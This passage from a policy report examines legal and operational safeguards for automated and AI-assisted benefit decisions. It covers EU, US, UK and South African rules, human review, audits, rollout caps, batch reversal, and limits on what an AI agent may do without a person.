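The same gap exists in benefit chains. A fraud score that nearly always leads an agency to stop a payment would fit the ruling closely. The official Dutch income figure is a harder case because it records a past fact and does not predict anyone's behaviour, although agencies must use it and so rely on it even more than banks rely on a credit score. The Court gave "decision" a broad meaning, so a claimant would have a good argument, but the right is not settled.

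Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German finding about how often low scores led to refusal. The Court did not set a minimum percentage, so an agency whose staff reject 30% of the flags they receive could argue that it does not draw on them strongly enough.

### What an explanation must contain

In a second credit case, an Austrian mobile phone operator turned down a customer, CK, because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as unable to afford €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information indicating that her credit was very good.

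In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data it had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

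This kind of explanation would help the cleaner. If she earns €900 a month and the stranger earns €600, the agency could tell her that she would have kept the allowance with an income of €900 instead of €1,500. She would see that €600 of the recorded income was not hers. To find out who supplied that figure, she could use another part of the GDPR, which entitles people to a copy of their data and to any available information about its source.

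In the EU, a company or agency cannot refuse to explain a decision just by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that Austria could not have a general rule denying access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. Under EU law, Telangana's argument that a private company had rights over the matching software would therefore not by itself justify refusing an explanation.

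### Correcting the record and the decisions based on it

Under Article 16 of the GDPR, people can have inaccurate data about themselves corrected. Article 19 requires the organisation that corrects the data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also tell the person who those recipients are, if asked.

This is the closest EU data protection law comes to a duty of correction at source. The tax authority must tell the benefit agency that the cleaner's income was wrong, and the agency must keep its own data accurate, but the GDPR does not expressly require it to reopen a refusal based on the old figure. Whether it must do so depends on national administrative law, and the deadline for an objection may have passed. The housing office may not hear of the correction, because it received the agency's decision and not the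 income figure.

The exception for disproportionate effort could also matter in large registries. A government that does not know who uses its data, as Widlak found in the Netherlands, cannot easily tell those users about a correction.

While the tax authority checks a disputed income figure, the cleaner can ask it to restrict the figure's use under Article 18 of the GDPR. The restriction could prevent new decisions based on the figure, with exceptions for reasons such as important public interests. But a benefit agency that cannot use the figure may have no basis for paying her, so the outcome would depend on what the agency does by default when it has no usable figure.

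A law could close the gap by requiring agencies to reopen every decision that relied on a corrected record, as Van Eck proposes for Dutch chains. The main objection is that people and agencies must be able to treat old decisions as final. A correction can also go against the claimant. If the tax authority discovered that the cleaner had earned more than it thought, reopening every decision could leave her with years of debts. Lawmakers could limit this risk by making reopening automatic only when the correction favours the claimant.

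Dutch claimants may also need to go to two courts. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026) explain in *Netherlands* that the administrative courts hear challenges to individual decisions, while the civil courts hear challenges to an agency's use of an automated system. An administrative court can consider whether the rule behind an individual decision is lawful, but only as part of a challenge to that decision.

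In 2020, a civil case stopped SyRI, a system that linked data from many Dutch government agencies to produce reports on people at risk of committing welfare fraud. *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) describes how the District Court of The Hague found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because it lacked transparency and safeguards. The ruling protected people who had never complained, which an individual appeal rarely does. But the government responded by proposing legislation that the paper calls arguably more invasive.

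### The AI Act from December 2027

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems that assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. The European Commission's page of examples, *Essential Services*, includes a system that cross-checks external databases to decide on a claim. It also includes software that flags applications for possible fraud, even if a caseworker then takes over, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

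Tools that only summarise medical reports or look up facts such as an applicant's age can be exempt if a caseworker must review the information. This exemption could cover a summary that leaves out a doubt expressed in the original report, and a caseworker who checks only the summary will not notice the omission. *Essential Services Spotlight*, a note by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the Commission's guidelines on these categories as a draft open for consultation.

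The Act also excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so it probably would not cover Robodebt's averaging or most of the Dutch decisions Van Eck studied.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires agencies that use high-risk AI systems to assign trained staff with the authority to oversee them, and to tell people that the system is being used on them. Agencies must also keep automatic logs for at least six months and, if they control the input data, ensure that those data are relevant. In a chain of linked systems, the agency using the AI may not control the data it receives from others.

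Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an agency bases a decision on such a system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The explanation covers the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. An AlgoSoc commentary questions how much this adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but concludes that Article 86 can still be useful. One advantage is that it applies when a person makes the decision using the AI's output, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must let people challenge decisions effectively.

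Claimants will have to wait until 2 December 2027 for most of these protections. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union adopted the later date for benefit systems in 2026, partly because the technical standards were not ready. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by then.

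Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems already in use on 2 December 2027 will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that introduces an eligibility tool in mid-2027 could therefore use it for three years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The amendment did not postpone the Article 86 right to an explanation, but that right depends on the high-risk classification, so people probably cannot use it before December 2027.

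### Hearings before a loss in the United States

American law gives some claimants more protection before they lose a benefit. New York City used to end welfare payments after seven days' notice and hold a full hearing only afterwards. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a hearing before welfare ends. Recipients must be told the reasons, be able to speak and question witnesses, and get a decision from somebody impartial.

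The Court reasoned that people on welfare may have nothing else to live on while they wait. It accepted that the state would pay some ineligible people in the meantime and might never recover the money.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court decided that Social Security disability benefits could stop before a hearing. It weighed three factors, which American courts still use:

- how much the person stands to lose
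- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and the Court considered doctors' reports more reliable than the evidence in many welfare cases. The two sides also disagreed about the error rate. Reviewers had reversed 58.6% of the appealed decisions in one group, but only 3.3% of decisions overall. The first figure covers only appealed decisions, and the second counts every unappealed decision as correct. Michigan's fraud findings had the same problem until the state reviewed unappealed cases.

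A wrong automated match could satisfy the second factor if someone has measured how often such matches are wrong. If an American agency had made HMRC's suspensions, most of which turned out to be wrong, they would be strong evidence for a hearing before suspension.

Federal rules for Medicaid and food assistance generally let people keep their benefits during an appeal if they file it soon enough after the notice. A person who loses the appeal may have to repay those benefits. The protection also depends on the notice arriving, and in Tennessee, DiJuana Davis's letters went to another family's address.

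### Verification before action on matched data

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 deals with decisions based on another agency's records. It covers many cases in which agencies compare federal records with other federal or state records to check eligibility for federal benefits or recover payments. Before comparing the records, the agencies must sign an agreement that states the purpose of the comparison, which records they will use and how they will verify the results.

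The agency may not normally reduce, stop or refuse a payment because of a match until it has done three things:

1. It has independently verified the information.
2. It has sent the person a notice of its findings and how to contest them.
3. It has waited for the response period in the programme's own rules, or 30 days if there is none.

For income, the agency must confirm the amount, whether the person actually had access to the money, and when they had it. Because it must confirm the timing, it cannot average income the way Robodebt did.

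The Privacy Act of 1974, which the 1988 law amended, also requires federal agencies to keep an account of many disclosures. If an agency corrects a record at a person's request, it must inform the recipients listed in that account. Article 19 of the GDPR imposes a similar duty, but neither provision requires the recipients to redo their decisions. The Privacy Act protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents.

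### Exceptions and the federal data-sharing orders

The 1988 Act has several important exceptions:

- It does not apply if neither set of records belongs to a federal agency. It therefore probably did not cover Michigan's matches, which used state records.
- An agency's data integrity board can waive independent verification if the data show only a person's identity and the amount of a federal benefit, and the board is highly confident that they are accurate.
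- The Act excludes some comparisons for statistics, taxation and law enforcement, as well as many that use only one agency's own records.
- Later laws excluded fraud-related matches by the federal health department and matches that inspectors general carry out in their reviews.

In March 2025 President Trump signed an order on "eliminating information silos". It told agencies to share and consolidate unclassified records and to seek unfettered access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The Agriculture Department cited the order in May 2025 when it asked states for data on food-assistance recipients, and a group of states sued.

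An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and this one applies only as far as the law allows. The agency must therefore still verify any match covered by the 1988 Act and notify the person before stopping a payment. But if consolidation makes two agencies' records part of one agency's own systems, a later comparison between them might count as internal and not be subject to the Act's requirements. Due process and the rules of each benefit programme would still apply.

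A 2019 law also allows the White House budget office to waive the written agreement for Do Not Pay, the Treasury's service for checking payments before they go out. That waiver does not remove the separate duties to verify and notify.

### Changes in Britain and South Africa

Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations to make significant decisions by software alone on most legal grounds, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

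These safeguards apply if no person had "meaningful" involvement in the decision. HMRC's staff suspended each Child Benefit payment themselves, but HMRC's procedure gave them little choice. Even if a court decided that their involvement was not meaningful, the Act would not have required HMRC to warn claimants before stopping their payments or to keep paying them during a dispute, the two protections that HMRC added in March 2026.

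In South Africa, the main dispute concerns the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 a month to adults with little or no income. The social security agency checks applicants against government databases and their bank accounts. Money from a relative can look like income, even if it was a one-off gift or a loan.

Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged these rules. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favour. It objected to the online-only application, the broad definition of income, and database and bank checks that excluded eligible people. It also found fault with appeals that did not allow new evidence. Without new evidence, an appeal that repeats the same database check cannot correct a mistake in the database.

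The government sought leave to appeal. In South Africa this normally suspends a court's order until the appeal process ends, so a successful challenge to the system does not immediately help the people it excluded.

### How the rules compare

The table compares the European, American and British rules with what the cleaner needs. "Notified only" means other agencies must be told of a correction but need not reconsider their decisions.

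| Rules | Notice before loss | Data and rule | Correction of source record | Payment meanwhile | Later decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No | Yes, if software decides alone | Yes | No | Notified only |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Only that AI is in use | Main elements of the decision | No | No | No |
| *Goldberg* | Yes | Yes | No | Until the hearing | No |
| US matching and privacy laws | Yes | Findings of the match | Federal records only | Until verification and notice are complete | Notified only |
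| UK data protection law | No | Yes, if software decides alone | Yes | No | Notified only |

American law protects people most before they lose a benefit, while the strongest protection in European law is the right to an explanation. None of these rules requires the housing office to reopen its decision when the tax authority corrects its record of the cleaner's income.

### What an agent must record

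Running an AI agent again a year after a disputed decision might give a different answer, and the registers may have changed by then. The agency therefore needs a record from the time of the decision. For each step in the cleaner's claim, it would have to contain four things:

| What to keep | Example |
|---|---|
| Data as the agent read them | Two wage entries, €900 and €600, with the names and identity numbers on each |
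| Source and time | Tax authority's wage register, record number, 4 April, 09:12 |
| Rule version | Family allowance income limit in force from 1 January |
| Action | Added the wages, drafted a refusal, sent the result to the housing office |

The first entry must be a copy, not just a link to the register. Once the tax authority removes the €600, a link would lead to the correct income, which would not explain the refusal. The copy must also keep blank answers, error messages and any doubts recorded in the source.

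The names and identity numbers would show that the second wage entry belonged to someone else. Without them, staff would see only that the agent had added €900 and €600 correctly.

The rule version matters because benefit rules and income limits change, often every year. If the agent used last year's limit, the refusal could be wrong even though all the data was correct. An agency that records the version can also find everyone else it assessed against the wrong limit.

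The last entry makes correction at source possible. If the agency can search its logs by source record, it can list every decision that used the €600 and every office that received the result. An explanation the agent writes afterwards cannot replace this record, because it may leave out a step or give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

The AI Act requires less than this. Its logging rules are general for most high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 12* lists specific minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. Those contents include which database the system checked and which input led to a match, details that benefit claimants also need.

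Six months may also be too short, since people like Kristen Mendyk in Michigan may learn of a decision only years later. An agency should keep the record for at least as long as the claimant can challenge the decision or be made to repay the benefit. It would then hold sensitive copies for years, so it should let only staff who handle disputes and corrections see them.

### Explanations and lost payments

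CK's case supports the objection that an explanation alone does not restore payments. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained its assessment properly. The company gave CK nothing more, yet the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling refused to enforce it. She was still in court over the explanation when the CJEU ruled more than five years later, and a family without its food allowance could not wait that long.

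Explanations still matter when the claimant cannot otherwise know what to correct. A list of the income TennCare had found would have shown Caudill that her SSI payments were missing. But she would still have needed insurance while TennCare corrected the error.

A right to an explanation also helps only people who use it. Suppose an agency wrongly stops payments to 1,000 people and 7% of them appeal, about the same share as in Michigan. Even if an explanation enables all 70 to win, the other 930 still lose their money. AI-assisted appeals may raise that share, but some people will never open the letter. Requiring the agency to check with employers before stopping any payment would instead protect 500 people without an appeal, even if the check caught only half of the mistakes.

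## Human review, monitoring and stopping an automated chain

Checking with an employer before stopping a payment takes time, so agencies more often promise that a member of staff will review what the software proposes. A reviewer can spot a misread payslip, but an error that entered the chain at another agency is harder to spot because the rest of the file may already be consistent with it.

### What studies of human review have found

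Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and found two problems with relying on human review. First, people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they don't provide the protection the policies assume. In London, police officers checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Explanations of an algorithm's recommendations do not reliably help, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more. Second, the promise of review makes flawed systems look safe and shifts blame from the leaders who chose them to the staff who operate them.

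Much of this evidence comes from artificial settings. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output) and four that did not. Many of the nine studies tested online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. When specialists did a task from their own job, the bias was much weaker or absent.

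People can also defer selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted, and found no general tendency to follow algorithms. But participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on AI in public benefits, cites this result as a limit of human oversight. The result suggests that staff may scrutinize a fraud flag least when it confirms what they already suspect.

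The best evidence in favour of human review comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in an American county where social workers decide which reported families to investigate. The workers could consult a risk score from 1 to 20 for a randomly chosen group of families. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, with no increase in investigations. The workers did not follow the score mechanically, and Grimon and Mills estimate that they did better than the score would have alone. The trial could not test this directly, because it had no group in which the algorithm decided.

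Those workers discussed each family in teams of about five and had information that the algorithm lacked. A benefits officer working alone from an AI agent's summary has neither advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Michigan and Telangana both made it harder for staff to overrule the software than to agree with it. An agency could require equally detailed written reasons for either choice.

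It could also ask reviewers to form their own view before they see the software's answer. According to Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, this makes reviewers less likely to adopt the software's mistakes, but takes longer because they have to read the file first.

### What a six-minute review can find

If software flags 100,000 cases and each review takes six minutes, the work takes

100,000 × 6 ÷ 60 = 10,000 hours

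or about six staff-years at 1,650 working hours a year. Six minutes is realistic for a narrow check. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, cites a state where experienced caseworkers took under 5 minutes to check a household's income and about 7.5 minutes when they also checked other parts of the case.

At €40 an hour, a six-minute review costs €4, so it pays for itself if it prevents one wrongful loss of €250 in every 60 cases or so. But six minutes is only long enough to compare a payslip with the figure in the file, not to ring the employer or ask the cleaner from the earlier examples whether the man at her address is a lodger. If those enquiries took 45 minutes a case, the agency would need about 45 staff-years.

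A long review queue can harm people even if every review is correct. If all 100,000 flags arrive overnight and the agency has six reviewers, the last case waits a year and the average case six months. If payments stop during the wait, entitled people go without benefits for six months on average.

AI could direct reviewers to the part of a file that may contain an error. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation of food-assistance cases, choosing cases by statistical risk alone cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags for specific discrepancies. The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags are correct. The combined method remained cheaper under a wide range of other assumptions, but no state has tested it in this form. It also cannot find errors that leave no trace in the file, such as an applicant's failure to mention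 a job.

### Paying during a check and asking a second source

An agency can protect people from both the queue and reviewers' mistakes by continuing to pay until it has finished a check. Suppose it flags 10,000 people who each receive €250 a month, half of them are ineligible, and the checks take a month. Continuing to pay sends €1.25 million to ineligible people and prevents entitled people from losing the same amount. Each month of delay adds to the cost and to what recipients may have to repay if the agency decides against them. A deadline for the agency helps, as long as a person makes a decision when it arrives and the payment does not simply lapse.

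This safeguard does not help new applicants, who have no payment to continue. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming people eligible when a lack of oversight staff delays decisions. Dishonest applicants could exploit a known backlog, so an agency might limit these provisional payments to people whose identity it has confirmed.

Checking a flag against an independent second source before anyone loses money stops many errors that began elsewhere in the chain. Suppose a data match wrongly flags 2% of entitled people. If employers wrongly confirm one in ten of those flags, only 0.2% lose their payments. But if the second source is a database copied from the first, it will contain the same mistakes and the rate will stay at 2%. For example, Dutch offices that all take addresses from the civil registry cannot usefully confirm one another's records.

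Requiring a second source takes staff and employers time, and sometimes no second source exists. For example, a self-employed plasterer may be the only person who knows what they earned in March. As with Van Eck's proposal for Dutch chains, limiting the rule to decisions that take money away would reduce the delay.

### Weekly caps and staged rollouts

A cap on cases limits the damage before anyone notices a fault:

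people wrongly affected = cases per week × share that are wrong × weeks until someone notices

If half the cases are wrong and the agency notices after eight weeks, a cap of 100 cases a week limits the number of wrong cases to 400. At 5,000 a week, there would be 20,000. HMRC used a cap when it restarted its travel-data checks in 2026.

At a cap of 100 a week, 50,000 flagged cases would take almost ten years, so the cap has to rise. It should rise only when enough cases have closed, including those of people who did not reply, because early results can differ from later ones. A cap also fails if it applies to only one agency's decisions, because a hundred stopped allowances may lead to a hundred stopped rent subsidies at an office that has no cap.

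A staged rollout introduces the whole procedure in one area or group at a time. The agency has to run two procedures at once, and people in the later areas wait longer for any improvement. But the agency can compare areas with and without the new system, as researchers did in Jharkhand. Andhra Pradesh's slow rollout also left time to keep manual overrides in place.

The comparison is useful only if the next stage resembles the previous one. HMRC got little warning from its pilot about the rollout, because the procedure had changed in between. An agency should run a new trial after any such change, or after replacing the language model behind an agent. The trial should also include places where the data may be unusual, as they were in Northern Ireland.

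### Random audits of refusals

Audits can measure errors that no reviewer or claimant has noticed. The agency draws a random sample of people it has refused or cut off, investigates each case afresh, and counts how many were entitled. If it finds 15 wrongful refusals in a sample of 300, the estimated error rate is 5%. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 300) = 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points either way. If the agency refused 40,000 people that year, between about 1,000 and 3,000 of the refusals were wrong. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of refusals, so a large country needs no bigger sample than a small one. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Even finding no wrongful refusals in 300 cases would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%.

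At two hours a case, the audit takes 600 hours, or a little over four months of one person's work. It can fail in several ways:

- The auditors may consult the same registers as the original decision and repeat its mistakes. They need to speak to claimants and employers.
- Some people will not answer. If auditors cannot reach 60 of the 300, the true share in the sample could be anywhere from 5% to 25%, depending on how many of the 60 were entitled.
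- A random sample can miss a rare fault. If a faulty rule caused 200 of the 40,000 refusals, there is a 22% chance that none of them will be in the sample. Extra samples of riskier cases, such as those with an unanswered query, would help.

Software could supplement the audit by checking every refusal against the eligibility rules. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system that does this for food-assistance notices in California, using 50 contested cases. A tool like this might detect a refusal based on a condition that is not in the rules, but it would miss one that applied the correct rule to someone else's wages.

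Appeals are a poor substitute for an audit, as the two conflicting error rates in *Mathews v. Eldridge* suggest. Suppose 2,000 of the 40,000 refusals are wrong, 140 of those people appeal, and 112 win. Successful appeals are then 0.28% of refusals, although the true error rate is 5%. If another 60 people who were not entitled appeal and lose, 56% of all appeals succeed, far above the true error rate. The number of appeals may also fall because notices have become harder to understand.

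### When to stop the system

An agency needs to decide in advance what audit result will make it suspend the system, because officials who have promised savings will find reasons to continue. Suppose it accepts a 5% error rate and audits 200 stopped payments a week. It expects about 10 errors, and could suspend the system if it finds 18 or more. If the true rate is still 5%, it will find that many by chance in about 1% of weeks, or roughly once every year and a half. If the rate has doubled to 10%, it has about a 70% chance of finding that many in any one week, and over 90% within two weeks.

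When an agency suspends the system, it should keep making payments and stop withdrawing them. The drawback is that ineligible people also keep their payments while staff look for the fault.

Weekly audits are too slow to catch a faulty update that cuts off thousands of people overnight. Simple counts can reveal the problem sooner. If a batch would end more than twice the usual number of payments, ordinary software could hold it until a person has examined it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend watching for sudden increases in a particular kind of notice, and for sudden falls in how often staff overrule the AI. Such a fall may mean the AI has improved or staff have stopped checking. They also want agencies to be able to return quickly to a process run entirely by people, which requires keeping enough staff who know how to do the work.

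However, totals can hide a local problem. In Haryana, a threshold for each district would have been more likely than a statewide one to flag the mass stoppage in Yamunanagar.

### Reversing a whole batch

After stopping the system, the agency has to decide whether to restore payments to people who have already lost them before reviewing their cases. Suppose the system stopped 10,000 payments of €250 a month, 6,000 of them wrongly, and the agency needs a year to review them all. If payments stay off until each review, the 6,000 entitled people miss six months on average, or €9 million in total. If the agency restores all payments first, the 4,000 ineligible people receive €6 million before their reviews. Restoring everyone does less harm overall, even if a euro wrongly withheld is only as harmful as a euro wrongly paid.

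The result would be different if only 500 of the 10,000 had been entitled. Restoring everyone would then cost €14.25 million in wrong payments to avoid €750,000 in missed ones. The agency would do better to look for a feature the 500 shared and restore only the people who have it.

Batch reversal requires a list of the people and offices affected and a record of what each person received before. It cannot undo some harms, such as DiJuana Davis's missed operation in Tennessee.

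### Who is responsible for the whole chain

There may be no single agency with the authority to order such a reversal. In *Ripple Effects of Law Execution Automation in Governmental Systems*, a master's thesis on Dutch benefits, Pel (2022) applies the safety engineering concept of a "system accident", a loss that arises from the way parts interact although no part has failed. Esther's lost parking permit fits this description, since the civil registry and the parking office may both have followed their rules.

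Pel found that Dutch authorities monitor individual laws, information chains or organisations, so policymakers may never learn of effects that cross between them. Nobody controls the whole system, and one ministry can change a benefit without another updating the rules that depend on it.

A named official could fill this gap if she had the power to collect error counts from every agency in the chain, stop one agency from passing decisions to another, and order any of them to make corrections. Agencies that answer to different ministers would have to give up some independence, and the official would need legal access to their records. Without those powers, she would only be someone to blame, much like the front-line staff in Green's account.

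The same person could also be responsible for approving new systems. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then submit the justification to public review. This would delay useful systems as well as harmful ones, so it makes most sense for systems that can take benefits away.

### What an AI agent may do alone

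Rystrøm and colleagues argue that agents need oversight while they run, because they take a series of actions and do not just produce one answer that somebody can check afterwards. A benefits agency could start by separating actions that are easy to undo from those that can leave someone without money.

| Action | Agent alone? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Search registers and copy figures | Yes | Separate software logs every source and unanswered query |
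| Ask a claimant or employer a question | Yes | Limit on requests per claim |
| Renew or increase a payment when all records agree | Yes, up to a set amount | Random audits |
| Refuse, reduce or stop a payment | No | A person reads the original documents and can decide to pay |
| Create a debt or record suspected fraud | No | A person needs evidence beyond a mismatch or silence |
| Send a negative decision to another agency | No | The claimant has had a chance to respond |

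The agency should enforce these limits through the agent's access rights as well as its instructions. If the agent's account cannot change the payment file, the agent cannot stop a payment by misunderstanding an instruction. When someone halts an agent halfway through a review, payments should continue at the last confirmed amount.

The agent should also hand over cases it cannot settle. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of income records that conflict with what an applicant declared. It warns that a system might not hand over control when it is uncertain unless its designers have built in a way to do so. It also advises agencies to treat a system as automated if staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

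These limits make reviewer capacity a problem again. If an agent handles a million claims and proposes a refusal or reduction in 10% of them, staff have 100,000 cases to review. An agency without enough reviewers should let the agent propose fewer such decisions rather than spend less time reviewing each case.

### Testing the chain

Agencies could test whether a correction reaches the rest of the chain by setting up fictional families in linked test copies of their systems. In one test, the tax authority would add a stranger's €600 to the cleaner's income and remove it a month later. Testers would then record which offices stopped her payments, which restored them, and how long each took. The benefit agency and the housing office could both apply their rules correctly and still fail this test, so testing each agency's agent separately would not reveal the problem.

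Another test could simulate a register that stops responding, to see whether the missing response leads to a refusal two agencies later. A stop drill would measure how long agencies keep sending out negative decisions after the official orders a stop.

Such tests require agencies to keep their test systems compatible, and invented families are likely to have tidier records than real ones. A computer simulation might cost less, but Pel designed one with simulated citizens and agencies and concluded that, in that form, it could not be used to explore how these effects arise. Rystrøm and colleagues say that no existing evaluation accurately captures how well agents do administrative tasks. Agencies would therefore still need a small, capped rollout after the tests.

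### When stopping a payment at once is justified

Every safeguard described here either lets some wrongful payments through or delays somebody's help. If four safeguards each add a week to a new claim, the applicant waits an extra month. In a programme with a fixed budget, paying ineligible people may leave less money for poor families on the waiting list. When flags nearly always indicate organised fraud with stolen identities, continuing to pay flagged claims mostly benefits criminals.

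The choice depends on how many of the people flagged are entitled. Let p be that share, H the harm of wrongly stopping one payment, and W the cost of wrongly making one. Stopping payments before the check is finished does less damage if

(1 − p) × W > p × H

which means that H ÷ W must be below (1 − p) ÷ p. The table gives this break-even point for a hypothetical check and for HMRC's results, counting everyone not found eligible as ineligible.

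| Group | Share entitled | Break-even: harm of a wrongful stop ÷ cost of a wrongful payment |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical check that is nearly always right | 5% | 19 |
| HMRC pilot, people investigated | 39% | 1.6 |
| HMRC first rollout, cases closed by July 2026 | 61% | 0.64 |
| HMRC first rollout, Northern Ireland | 90% | 0.11 |

Suppose a payment is €250 and the agency later recovers an average of €100 of it from each ineligible person, so W is €150. For a group like the one in HMRC's pilot, stopping at once is justified only if a wrongful stop does less than about €240 of harm. With the hypothetical check, the limit is €2,850. If the agency backdates the payment, H covers what the family suffers in the meantime, such as late fees, borrowing or missed meals. H may be small for a family with savings and far above either limit for a family that is evicted.

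How much a missed meal should count against a wasted payment is a political decision. An audit can measure p, however, and a wrong estimate of p can reverse the choice between suspending people and paying them during the check. HMRC had forecast that 64% of the people it suspended would be ineligible, which puts the break-even at 1.8. If a wrongful stop and a wrongful payment are equally bad, suspending people at once was the better choice based on the forecast, but the actual results show that it would have been better to pay them until the check was finished.
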